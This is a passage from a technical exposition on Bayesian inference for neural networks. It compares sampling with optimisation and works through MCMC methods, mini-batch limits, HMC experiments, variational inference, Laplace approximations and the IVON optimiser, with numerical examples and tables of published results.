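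Bayesian inference has similar hardness results. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard, and Dan Roth showed in 1996 that even approximate answers are hard to compute. A belief network is a diagram of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, with known probabilities linking them, so these theorems are not about the weights of neural networks.

Tosh and Dasgupta (2019) show in *The Relative Complexity of Maximum Likelihood Estimation, MAP Estimation, and Sampling* that, under mild conditions on the prior, drawing approximate samples from the posterior is at least as hard as finding the maximum likelihood setting. Their proof works by copying the data. In the example with three possible biases, copying the ten flips ten times would raise the posterior probability of a bias of 0.7 from 0.68 to above 0.999. A posterior sample is then almost certain to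 be the maximum likelihood answer, so any method that could always sample quickly would also solve maximum likelihood quickly. Tosh and Dasgupta applied this result to mixtures of bell curves and to topic models, which sort documents by theme.

This ranking holds only for methods that must work on every data set, including copied ones. For particular families of functions, either task can be easier. In the examples that follow, f is the function to minimise, and sampling means drawing w with probability proportional to exp(−λ f(w)). If f is the average loss on n examples, λ corresponds to n.

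*Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2018) studies functions of d variables that are bumpy inside a bounded region and bowl-shaped outside it. For a sampler that works like gradient descent with random noise added at each step, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to d. For any optimiser, it grows exponentially with d in the worst case, because the minimum can lie in any one of exponentially many small pits. An optimiser has to find the right pit, but a sampler can miss it with little error because the pit contains little of the probability.

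*Computational Separations between Sampling and Optimization* (Talwar, 2019) gives a simpler example. Suppose the slope of f never exceeds 1 and w must lie within distance 1 of the origin. When λ = 1, a sampler can pick random points and accept or reject each one according to its value of f. This takes at most about seven tries on average, in any number of dimensions. Finding the minimum to within 0.01 in 100 dimensions can take about 10¹⁴⁰ evaluations of f.

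The sampler's advantage depends on having little data, because the limit on its number of tries is exp(2λ), which is about 10⁸⁷ when λ = 100. *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions* (He and Zhang, 2025) considers smooth functions in general, limiting only how spread out the distribution is. In the worst case, the number of evaluations needed for sampling grows exponentially with d, and over a wide range of cases optimisation needs vastly more.

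Talwar also proved the reverse, that some functions are NP-hard to sample from even though gradient descent can minimise them from a random start. The construction uses a graph, a set of points joined by links, and makes f lowest at the longest loop. Talwar plants one long loop where it is easy to find. The rest of the graph contains either exponentially many loops of the same length or none, and it is NP-hard to tell which. An optimiser can return the planted loop in either case. A correct sampler must return it almost every time if it is the only loop of that length and almost never if there are others, so sampling is NP-hard too. *Separations between #BIS and #IS* (2026) gives a similar example, adding points to a graph so that optimisation becomes trivial while sampling stays hard, but describes the example as artificial.

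People don't train networks with loss functions like these. On the networks used in practice, gradient descent from a random start reliably reaches a low loss. This advantage of maximum likelihood is an observed fact, and no general theorem guarantees it. It may be partly due to selection, because engineers have spent decades keeping the designs that gradient descent trains well and dropping the others, while few have chosen a design because its posterior was easy to sample.

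### Stopping short of the maximum

Engineers also accept parameters that fall short of the maximum likelihood. Ma and colleagues note that a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero, is much easier to find than the true minimum of the loss. The number of gradient evaluations this takes depends on how close to zero the gradient has to be, and need not grow exponentially with d.

Training a large network often does not even bring the gradient close to zero. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that the gradient shrank as expected during training on CIFAR-10, a small image data set, and for the language model BERT. It hardly shrank for GPT-2, and it grew on ImageNet, a large image collection, although the optimisers were still making steady progress.

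*Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) reports similar behaviour in a language model with 120 million weights, trained on 200 billion tokens. A correction to the optimiser removed most of the late growth and notably lowered the loss, so the training method caused part of the effect. On ImageNet the correction removed a sharp rise at the end, but a slower increase remained.

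Stopping short of the maximum likelihood can be an advantage. In the one-weight molecule model, the loss on the two training molecules keeps falling as w grows, so no value of w is best. The model approaches certainty that every molecule with a positive x is active, and two molecules are too little evidence for that certainty. After two training steps, w = 1.09 and the model gives a molecule with x = 2 a 90% chance of being active. Researchers disagree about whether early stopping and mini-batch noise together act like a hidden prior.

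An engineer can decide when to stop training by checking the loss on held-out examples, which takes one prediction per example. There is no way to tell with similarly little computation whether a set of posterior samples has missed an important region.

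## Drawing samples from the posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples weights by a random walk instead of drawing them from the prior without regard to the data. Each point on the walk is one setting of the weights, and the walk is designed to visit settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Averaging the predictions over these points approximates the Bayesian model average. Neal used an MCMC method to get his early results on small data sets.

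### One step of the walk

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm is the basic version. From the current setting w, the computer repeats three operations:

1. Propose. Add a small random change to the weights, which gives a candidate w′.
2. Compare. Divide the posterior probability of w′ by that of w.
3. Decide. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below the ratio, move to w′. If not, stay at w and count w once more.

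Nobody has to compute the evidence, because it appears in both posterior probabilities and cancels:

p(w′ | D) / p(w | D) = [p(D | w′) · p(w′)] / [p(D | w) · p(w)]

In the example of the coin with three possible biases and seven heads in ten flips, suppose the walk is at 0.7 and the candidate is 0.5. The priors are equal, so the ratio is 0.000977 / 0.002224, or 0.44, and the walk moves 44% of the time. In the other direction the ratio is above 1, so the walk always moves. If the candidate is equally likely to be either of the other two biases, moves in the two directions balance when the walk spends 68% of its time at 0.7 and 30% at 0.5, which are the posterior probabilities from the table.

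The likelihood of w′ is a product over all n examples, so deciding whether to accept w′ requires a prediction for every example. With a million examples, the sampler must make a million predictions to decide on one small move, which it may then reject.

### Why a mini-batch cannot make the decision

A small random batch of data is enough for a training step, but it can be too noisy for deciding whether to move from w to w′, because that decision depends on the total change in log-likelihood over the whole dataset. Suppose there are a million examples, and the change per example has a standard deviation of 0.01. A batch of 1,000 gives the average change with an error of about 0.01 / √1,000, or 0.000316. The error in the total is a million times larger, about 316 nats.

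Metropolis–Hastings is sensitive to differences of about 1 nat in log posterior density. It accepts a candidate that is 1 nat worse than the current sample 37% of the time and one that is 5 nats worse 0.7% of the time. It should accept a candidate that is 100 nats worse about once in 10⁴³ tries, but if the estimated difference has a standard error of 316 nats, it accepts that candidate about 38% of the time.

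To reduce the error to 1 nat, the batch would need about 990,000 of the million examples. Smaller moves reduce the standard deviation across examples, but they also slow the walk. If the moves are about as wide as the posterior of a regular one-weight model, the standard deviation falls to around 0.001, and the batch still needs half the data for an error of 1 nat.

*On Markov chain Monte Carlo methods for tall data* (Bardenet, Doucet and Holmes, 2015) reviews many attempts to get around this. One family of methods uses a random estimate of the likelihood instead of the exact value. These methods work best when the variance of the estimated log-likelihood is between about 1 and 3, and they become very inefficient above 10. In the example above, the variance is 100,000. They typically fail when the estimate for a poor setting is far too high by chance, because the walk then rejects almost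 every later candidate.

Another approach is to split the data among many computers, sample a separate posterior on each, and combine the results. This works if each posterior is a bell curve. Otherwise the posteriors may hardly overlap, and then there is no reliable way to combine them. Bardenet and colleagues also built a sampler that often uses only part of the data, using a fast approximation to the log-likelihood whose error they can bound. It did well only where the posterior was already very close to the bell curve of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, and a neural network's posterior is not close to that curve.

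### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A second weakness of Metropolis–Hastings in high dimensions is that random changes to thousands of weights nearly always make the fit worse. To have a reasonable share of candidates accepted, the sampler must make tiny moves, so it explores the posterior very slowly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the method in Neal's thesis, uses gradients to propose distant candidates that still fit well.

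The idea comes from physics. Picture a landscape whose height at w is −log p(w | D), so that probable settings lie in valleys. The computer gives a particle at w a random push and follows its path. The push is a list m of d random numbers, one per weight. With a small step size Δ, each step of the path is:

m ← m + (Δ/2) × slope of the log posterior at w
w ← w + Δ × m
m ← m + (Δ/2) × slope of the log posterior at the new w

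After many such steps, the end of the path becomes the candidate. If the simulation were exact, the particle's total energy (its height plus half the sum of the squares of m) would stay constant, and the computer could accept every candidate. A finite step size introduces small errors, which an accept-or-reject decision at the end corrects.

HMC therefore needs all n examples to compute each gradient along the path and to decide whether to accept the endpoint. A path of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 full gradients and yields at most one new sample.

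### Langevin dynamics with mini-batches

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed in 2011, drops the accept-or-reject decision altogether. Its update is a training step plus random noise:

w ← w + (ε/2) × [slope of log p(w) + (n/B) × sum of the log-likelihood slopes in the batch] + √ε × z

Here ε is the step size, B is the number of examples in the batch, and z is d random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. Without the noise in the last term, this is ordinary mini-batch training with weight decay. The noise stops the weights from settling at a peak of the posterior. If ε shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate, the weights visit settings in proportion to their posterior probability.

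At any fixed step size, the samples are biased because the steps are not infinitely small and because the error in the mini-batch gradient adds noise that the formula does not account for. Both effects tend to spread the samples too widely.

Suppose a model has one weight, a million examples and a bell-shaped posterior with a standard deviation of 0.001. The slope varies between examples with a standard deviation of 1, and each batch contains 1,000 examples. If each step moves the weight 10% of the way to the centre, the deliberate noise per step is about 0.00045 and the mini-batch error is about 0.0032. The samples end up with a standard deviation of 0.0073, seven times too wide. This jitter does little harm in training, but in sampling we want to measure the width.

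Smaller steps help, because the mini-batch error shrinks in proportion to ε while the deliberate noise shrinks only in proportion to √ε. To get the variance right to within 1%, ε has to fall by a factor of 5,000. It then takes about 50,000 steps, or 50 epochs, for the influence of the starting point to fall to 37% of its initial value. Using all million examples in every step also takes about 50 epochs for the same accuracy, so mini-batches don't reduce the computation in this model.

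Small batches can still look good when judged by accuracy. In *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks*, Millard, Murphy and colleagues (2026) moved a population of weighted copies of a network with 61,706 weights by short HMC paths. On handwritten digits, the run took 10,659 seconds with all the data and 453 seconds with batches of 500, while accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.6%. A run that used batches for the first 90% and all the data for the rest took 1,536 seconds and reached 97.8%. But accuracy doesn't reliably show whether the spread of the weights is right. In the one-weight example, the average of the samples is correct even when they are spread seven times too widely.

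### A limit on what mini-batches can save

Johndrow, Pillai and Smith (2020), in *No Free Lunch for Approximate MCMC*, show that the one-weight result is no accident. For a wide range of samplers that look at part of the data in each step, at least one of these must hold:

- The walk explores so slowly that the total saving is small, at most a factor of about log n, even if each step is very cheap.
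- The distribution that the walk samples from is far from the true posterior.
- The sampler relies on summaries, computed in advance from all the data, that nearly determine the posterior by themselves.

For a million examples, log n is about 14. For many specific samplers, Johndrow and colleagues can tighten the limit to a factor that does not grow with n.

Suppose a sampler has used only some of the examples, and someone replaces the others with different ones from the same source. The posterior shifts noticeably, but the sampler's output so far would have been the same with either data set, so it cannot be an accurate sample from both posteriors. The sampler therefore has to use nearly all the data before it can produce a fresh sample from the right distribution.

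Good summaries of the data solve this problem, and some models have them. For a coin, the numbers of heads and tails contain all the information the flips provide about its bias. But when such summaries exist, MCMC can usually run on them alone, so mini-batches are unnecessary.

The log n theorem covers generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, and reversible samplers, which in the long run move between any two settings equally often in each direction, as in the coin example. Johndrow and colleagues leave open whether some non-reversible samplers could do better, and whether mini-batches might save more computation on models for which ordinary MCMC's running time grows faster than n. Nobody has extended the theorem to neural networks, though the intuition behind it does not depend on the model being simple.

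It also explains why the same trick works so well for training. Maximum likelihood also needs all the data, but one or a few passes may be enough. An accurate sampler has to go through nearly all of it again for each independent sample.

### Sixty million epochs

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC with exact gradients on modern networks to get a reference for judging methods that need less computation. They say that HMC is impractical for most real uses.

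Their main network was a ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers and roughly 270,000 weights. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 available images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so that the images would divide evenly among 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

The path length and the step size determined how much computation each sample took. For a bell-shaped distribution, a path of π/2 times the standard deviation ends at a point that is independent of the start. Izmailov and colleagues used the prior's standard deviation, 0.447, which gives a path length of 0.702. With a step size of 0.00001, each sample takes 70,248 steps, and each step needs a gradient over the whole training set.

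Larger steps would have required less computation but been less accurate. In a shorter test, the average probability of accepting a candidate was 72% at a step size of 0.00001 and 22% at 0.0001.

The experiment ran three chains, which are separate walks from different random starts. Each chain produced 290 samples, and the first 50 were discarded because the walk had not yet settled. Each sample took 70,248 epochs, so the three chains took about 61 million epochs, compared with 500 for ordinary training of the same network. Each sample took about an hour, so a chain took about 12 days.

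The table gives average accuracy on normal test images and on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained networks.

| Method | Epochs | Normal images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 500 | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 25,000 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
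| SGLD, one chain | 10,000 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| HMC, one chain | 20 million | 89.6% | 70.9% |

HMC did best on normal images and also gave the correct answers higher probability. It beat the same methods at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. This is good evidence that a careful Bayesian average can predict better than a single trained network. The size of the gap calls for some caution, because Izmailov and colleagues did not train on randomly altered copies of the images. This common practice helps ordinary training a great deal, but it has no clean interpretation as a likelihood.

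SGLD came within 0.3 percentage points of HMC's accuracy with about a two-thousandth of the computation, but their predictions differed. SGLD's top answer matched HMC's on 91.5% of the test images, whereas one HMC chain matched the other two combined on 94.0%.

Surprisingly, HMC did slightly worse on corrupted images than a single ordinary network and about six percentage points worse than the deep ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that this is because each HMC sample fits the training data less closely than a trained network does. Averaging hundreds of samples more than makes up for this on normal images, but not on corrupted ones. A small experiment on handwritten digits supports this explanation. Under heavy noise, an ordinary network got nearly 60% right and a single HMC sample about 20%, and HMC caught up when the researchers made the posterior much sharper than Bayes' rule prescribes.

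HMC was somewhat better than the deep ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. One common measure is the chance that a model is less confident about a randomly chosen unfamiliar image than about a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, HMC scored 0.88 and the deep ensemble 0.85. A specialised detector that does no posterior sampling scored 0.99.

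### Whether the chains covered the posterior

All these results describe Bayesian inference only if the chains sampled the posterior properly. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with the R-hat statistic, which compares the variation across all chains with the variation within each one. R-hat is close to 1 if every chain has explored the same distribution, and larger if each is stuck in its own region, because pooling the chains then adds variation.

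For the predicted probabilities, 91% of the R-hat values were below 1.1 on CIFAR-10 test images and 98% were on the film reviews. Most R-hat values for the weights were also small, but some were very large. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the chains did not fully explore the space of weights, but they found no evidence of a problem in the predictions, which the average is meant to produce.

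Chains can agree in their predictions and still sample the posterior badly, because the posterior is a distribution over weights. Suppose 99% of the posterior probability lies in one large region that none of the three chains has reached, and all three move through the same kinds of smaller region. Their predictions will agree and R-hat will be close to 1, but the average will be wrong. The error could matter a great deal if large regions tend to hold simpler functions that work better on new data, as the results on singular models and random guessing suggest. The chains would then give too much weight to poor solutions, which might explain the results on corrupted images.

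The large R-hat values for some weights make this objection plausible but do not settle it. Two chains can produce a large R-hat when their weights differ only in the order of the hidden units, which does not affect the predictions. The results on corrupted images do not show that the sampling failed either. Even an exact Bayesian average can do badly on images unlike its training data, because its model of the data no longer holds. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that a sampler can always miss regions that contain most of the probability.

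### Starting from a trained network

Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling has come to need much less computation since then, mainly because of where the chain starts. The engineer first trains a network in the usual way and then starts a short chain from its weights, which avoids a long search for good settings from a random start. Several networks trained from different starts give several chains, which can run in parallel. Sommer and Rügamer say that sampling from these starting points takes roughly as long as the training did. Older methods took 10 or 100 times as long.

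In one example, a network with fewer than 1,000 weights predicts the noise made by an aircraft wing. A single chain of 1,000 samples gave predictions as good as those of 35 separately trained networks and took less time.

For larger networks, they collect results from three other papers. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) sampled two image classifiers in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024) worked with larger image classifiers in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, and Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) worked with Llama 3 in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*. The table shows the loss on test data, where lower is better.

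| Network | Weights sampled | Comparison method | Its loss | Loss with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million (all) | Deep ensemble | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Vision transformer | 22 million (all) | Deep ensemble | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million (all) | One network with weights averaged late in training | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 | 218 million of 8 billion | One network, ordinary fine-tuning | 4.20 | 4.40 |

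The image results are encouraging, and they come from networks 40 to 270 times the size of the ResNet-20 that took 61 million epochs. But the samplers are not exact. Sommer and colleagues use mini-batch error as their only source of randomness and rescale it to be more even across the weights. Instead of a true accept-or-reject decision, which they say would take too much computation at this size and reject nearly every step, they use a simple rule that cancels any step with an unusually large numerical error. They acknowledge that some bias remains.

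Paulin and colleagues go through the mini-batches in one order and then in reverse, so that much of the error from the first pass cancels in the second. They prove that this makes the bias shrink with the square of the step size for losses with a single bowl-shaped minimum. Because neural networks do not have such losses, Paulin and colleagues add a penalty that keeps each chain close to its trained starting point, so each chain samples a neighbourhood of one solution. They trained each network for 20 epochs and sampled for 40, twice as many as for training. Compared with ensembles of the same size, the gains were small in accuracy but substantial in how well the predicted probabilities matched the outcomes. They report results on photographs of clothing, celebrity faces and chest X-rays, whereas Sommer and Rügamer's table lists the task as CIFAR-10.

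The Llama 3 result is the least like full Bayesian inference because Duffield and colleagues sampled only the last attention layer, under 3% of the weights, and left the rest fixed. They ran ten chains on science textbooks and kept the last sample from each. Then they gave the models 100 scientific statements with the final word missing, in English and in Samoan, a language the textbooks did not contain. Disagreement among the ten samples separated the two languages with a score of 0.95 on the measure used above for unfamiliar images, compared with 0.80 for the uncertainty of one ordinarily fine-tuned network.

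That is a useful gain, but the sampled model predicted the English words slightly worse, and the comparison did not include ten ordinarily fine-tuned networks. The improvement may therefore come from using ten networks rather than from sampling the posterior. Duffield and colleagues note that their sampler adds very little noise when there is a lot of data, so an ordinary deep ensemble already comes close to it. A single long chain did not measure epistemic uncertainty any better, which they attribute to the chain staying in one region of the posterior.

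Under the limit Johndrow and colleagues describe, these samplers are fast because they draw from a distribution that differs from the posterior. Sommer and Rügamer largely concede this, writing that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks on a realistic budget and that sampling "remains an approximate method". They claim that its approximations are better than those of its rivals. The evidence supports this for the image classifiers, though two of the four rows come from their own research group.

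### The cost of using the samples

Each posterior sample adds computation to every prediction, so using the samples would be computationally demanding even if drawing them took no computation. In the aircraft-noise example, producing one chain took less computation than training 35 networks, but its 1,000 samples require about 29 times as many predictions for each new case. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that recent Bayesian networks can be up to 1,000 times as computationally demanding to use as a single network, even with the work spread over ten processor cores. They regard this as the main practical obstacle once sampling is efficient.

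Storage is a smaller problem for networks of moderate size. At four bytes per weight, 1,000 copies of the network with 73 million weights take up 292 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary hard disk. Sommer and Rügamer recommend keeping nearly all samples and later compressing them into a smaller set that gives similar predictions. How to do this well is an open research question. For the very largest models, they argue that any organisation able to train one can also afford to store several copies. That may be true of disk space, but a company that answers millions of requests a day would also have to pay to run every extra copy on each request.

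Sampling only part of a network requires less memory and computation. Ten copies of Llama 3's last attention layer take up about 4 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, compared with 160 for ten copies of the whole model. The earlier layers are the same in every copy, so they only need to run once per prediction. However, the samples don't capture uncertainty about the other 97% of the weights.

### Models with billions of weights

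Sommer and Rügamer accept that sampling billions of weights is currently infeasible for most practitioners. The largest network in their table with every weight sampled has 73 million weights. The smaller version of Llama 3 has about 110 times as many, and the largest language models are far larger still.

Their estimate of the compute needed may not carry over to such models. An image classifier trains for many epochs, so a chain that takes as long as training also goes through the data many times. Language models often train for about one epoch, so a chain of the same length would go through the data only once more. The chain in the one-weight example needed 50 epochs to lose most of the influence of its starting point. Language models may behave differently, and a short chain near a trained solution may still improve their predictions. Sommer and colleagues found such an improvement in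 a small language model with 10.8 million weights, but nobody has shown that it persists at a thousand times that size.

The accuracy of a faster sampler would be hard to check on a large network. Izmailov and colleagues could compare such samplers with HMC because their network was small. If HMC needed as many steps per sample on a language model as it did on ResNet-20, one sample would take about as much computation as 70,000 pre-training runs.

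## Replacing the posterior with a simpler distribution

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a distribution that is easier to store and sample from. An engineer picks a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and an optimiser finds the member closest to the posterior. This turns averaging over weights into a minimisation problem, which gradient descent handles well.

### Averaging as an optimisation problem

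Call the simple distribution q. Variational inference measures its distance from the posterior by the KL divergence, which here is the logarithm of q(w) / p(w | D), averaged over q. By Bayes' rule, p(w | D) is likelihood times prior divided by evidence. Substituting this gives

KL(q ‖ posterior) = [average of loss(w) over q] + KL(q ‖ prior) + log p(D)

Nobody can compute the last term for a large network. But it is the same for every q, so the optimiser can ignore it and minimise the rest:

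objective(q) = [average of loss(w) over q] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The objective's lowest possible value is −log p(D), and only the posterior reaches it. Arnold Zellner showed in 1988 that Bayes' rule gives the solution to this minimisation when q can be any distribution (Khan, 2025, *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes*).

The coin with three possible biases and seven heads in ten flips shows how the two terms trade off.

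| Probabilities for biases 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | Average loss | KL to prior | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (the prior) | 7.51 | 0 | 7.51 |
| 0, 0, 1 (maximum likelihood) | 6.11 | 1.10 | 7.21 |
| 0.02, 0.30, 0.68 (the posterior) | 6.43 | 0.39 | 6.82 |

Maximum likelihood has the lowest average loss, but putting all the probability on one value after ten flips adds 1.10 nats to its total. The posterior has the lowest total, 6.82 nats, which is exactly −log of the evidence, 0.00109.

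### Why mini-batches are enough

The average loss is a sum over the n examples, and the KL term does not depend on the data. Scaling the loss on a mini-batch of B examples by n/B and adding the KL term therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the objective and its gradient, as in ordinary training. No step requires an accept-or-reject decision based on the whole data set.

The average over q covers every setting of the weights, but one random draw per training step gives an unbiased estimate of it. Suppose q gives each weight its own normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Each step draws a standard normal number z for each weight, sets w = m + σz, and runs backpropagation at w. If the derivative of the loss with respect to w is g, then the derivative with respect to m is g and the derivative with respect to σ is g × z.

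The KL term has a formula. If the prior is a bell curve around zero with standard deviation s, each weight contributes

log(s/σ) + (σ² + m²) / (2s²) − 1/2

The m² part is weight decay. The log(s/σ) part grows as σ shrinks, which stops the optimiser from collapsing q onto a single setting.

Mini-batch errors also do less harm in variational inference than in Langevin sampling, where they make the samples spread too widely. The width of the variational distribution is a parameter that the optimiser adjusts over thousands of steps, during which the batch errors largely cancel.

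### What a simple shape leaves out

The approximation can only be as good as the family of distributions it is chosen from. The natural choice is a Gaussian, the many-dimensional bell curve, with a mean for every weight and a covariance for every pair of weights. For d weights, the covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. For a billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁷ numbers, which take up 2 exabytes at four bytes each, compared with 4 gigabytes for the means.

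Engineers usually give each weight its own independent normal distribution. This doubles the number of stored values, because each weight needs a mean and a variance. Gillis and Trappenberg consider this a drawback, but it matters little during training because the standard optimisers for large networks already store at least one extra number per weight.

The more serious drawback is that independent distributions for each weight cannot represent how the weights depend on each other. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, and the two inputs were always equal in the training data. The data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. If each weight has a posterior standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.99, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.14 and the difference has a standard deviation of 2.0.

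The closest pair of independent bell curves has a standard deviation of only 0.14 for each weight, because the objective heavily penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, and wider curves would mostly miss the narrow ridge. With these curves, the sum and the difference of the weights both have a standard deviation of 0.20, which is a little too wide for the sum and ten times too narrow for the difference. If a new case has one positive input and one negative input, the prediction depends on the difference, so its error bars will be a tenth of the right size. People want epistemic uncertainty for unfamiliar cases like this one.

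A single Gaussian also covers only one region of the posterior. Suppose the posterior over one weight has two equal peaks, at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A Gaussian that matches one peak exactly has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. A Gaussian centred at zero with the same standard deviation as the whole posterior has a divergence of about 3.7, because it puts much of its probability between the peaks, where the posterior has almost none. Moving the peaks to −10 and 10 raises the wide Gaussian's divergence to about 18 and leaves the narrow one's unchanged, so the optimiser settles on one peak. This is harmless if the other peak is the same network with its hidden units reordered, but if the other peak makes different predictions, the average leaves them out.

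### A bell curve from the curvature

The Laplace approximation, which MacKay used for neural networks around 1990, needs no new training objective. The engineer trains a network to the peak of the posterior, then approximates the posterior with a Gaussian centered there whose log density has the same curvature at the peak. The Gaussian's covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of loss(w) − log p(w) at that point.

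For the one-weight molecule model with two tested molecules and a standard normal prior, the posterior peaks at w = 0.71, where the second derivative of the negative log posterior is 1.84. The approximate posterior is therefore a bell curve with mean 0.71 and standard deviation 1/√1.84 = 0.74. For a new molecule with x = 2, using only the peak weight gives an 81% chance of being active. Averaging over the bell curve gives 74%, a less confident prediction that is more appropriate with only two data points.

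With d weights, the table of second derivatives has d² entries, as a full covariance does, so smaller forms leave parts of it out. The block form keeps the dependencies between weights in the same layer and drops those between layers. The Kronecker-factored form also approximates each block with two small tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. The diagonal form keeps one curvature value per weight. A last-layer Laplace approximation treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain and fixes the rest. The following storage figures are for a billion weights in 1,000 layers, each with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs.

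| Covariance | Distinct numbers | Storage at 4 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 exabytes |
| One block per layer | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 2 petabytes |
| One block for the last layer only | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2 terabytes |
| Kronecker-factored blocks | 10⁹ | 4 gigabytes |
| Diagonal | 10⁹ | 4 gigabytes |

For square layers, the Kronecker-factored form therefore keeps some of the dependencies within a layer and uses the same storage as the diagonal form. The diagonal form has the same weakness as independent variational curves. In the two-weight example, it also gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.14.

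Exact second derivatives also take too long to compute for a large network, so practical Laplace methods estimate the curvature from ordinary gradients. Researchers have applied these methods to adapters on language models with billions of weights, although Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* that Laplace methods are impractical at any realistic scale.

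### IVON: learning the widths during training

Early variational methods updated the means and widths by ordinary gradient descent. They gave promising results in the early 2010s, but *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues, 2025) reports that they did not scale to larger networks. Khan writes that the disappointing results led people to believe the variational objective was inferior to the ordinary training loss.

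Khan and others instead attributed the problem to the optimiser. Shifting a bell curve's mean by 0.1 hardly changes the distribution if its standard deviation is 10, but changes it completely if the standard deviation is 0.01. An ordinary gradient step does not account for this difference. A natural gradient step measures distance by how much the distribution changes, so it moves uncertain weights further than well-determined ones.

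IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which Yuesong Shen and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds this into an algorithm that looks much like Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks. For each weight it stores a mean m and a running estimate h of the curvature. One step goes as follows:

1. Perturb. Draw w = m + σz.
2. Take the gradient. Run ordinary backpropagation on a mini-batch at w, which gives a slope g for each weight.
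3. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = g × (w − m) / σ².
4. Update h by moving it a small fraction ρ of the way towards ĥ and adding a small correction.
5. Update the mean: m ← m − α(g + δm) / (h + δ), where α is the step size and δ the strength of the weight decay.
6. Update the width: σ² = 1 / (λ(h + δ)), where λ is normally the number of examples, n.

The third step estimates the second derivative of the loss from its first derivative. Suppose the loss is 3w², so its first derivative is 6w and its second derivative is 6. With m = 1 and σ = 0.1, a draw of w = 1.1 has a first derivative of 6.6 and gives ĥ = 66, while a draw of w = 0.9 has a first derivative of 5.4 and gives ĥ = −54. These average to exactly 6, but each is far off, so IVON needs a running average over many steps.

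A large negative ĥ could push h + δ below zero, which would make the variance negative. The correction in the fourth step, ρ²(h − ĥ)² / (2(h + δ)), prevents this by ensuring that h + δ falls by at most half in one step.

Adam also divides each weight's step by a running number, but in Adam the number is the square root of the average squared gradient. Both algorithms need one gradient per step. The only sizeable extra computation in IVON is drawing the random numbers.

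Khan, who co-wrote the original IVON paper, reports that IVON trained the language model GPT-2 and the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50 almost as fast as AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, and reached slightly better accuracy.

### IVON on larger models

Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2026), in *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction*, trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights from scratch on about 50 billion tokens of web text. They trained it once with AdamW and once with IVON, for 100,000 steps each. Perplexity on held-out text (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) was 18.4 with AdamW and 18.0 with IVON, a difference of about 0.02 nats per token.

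They also tested a version that periodically computes gradients on a much larger batch and uses them to correct the noise in the small batches. This version reached 17.4 with the correction starting after 50,000 steps. But the correction needs extra gradients, and Daheim and colleagues found that tripling the batch size gave similar results for the same computation. They report no saving in training time.

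The OpenWebText collection has only about nine billion tokens, so the run went through it more than five times. IVON's small advantage is therefore consistent with Aitchison's argument that Bayesian methods should bring no benefit when every example is new.

A second line of work applies IVON to adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. LoRA, the most common kind, adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large weight matrix. If the large matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights, while two matrices of width 8 have only 65,536 together. Approximating a posterior over so few weights is much easier, but it leaves out all uncertainty about the frozen weights.

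*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) compared IVON with ordinary training and with two other Bayesian methods, a Laplace approximation and BLoB. BLoB is also variational, but it learns its widths by gradient descent and for only one of the two thin tables. Cong and colleagues trained adapters for the three-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 on six sets of commonsense questions and repeated each experiment five times. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

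| Method | Prediction | Accuracy | Calibration error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | One setting | 79.5% | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| IVON | Mean only | 80.8% | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| IVON | 10 draws | 80.7% | 10.1 | 0.65 |
| BLoB | Mean only | 80.1% | 10.9 | 0.65 |
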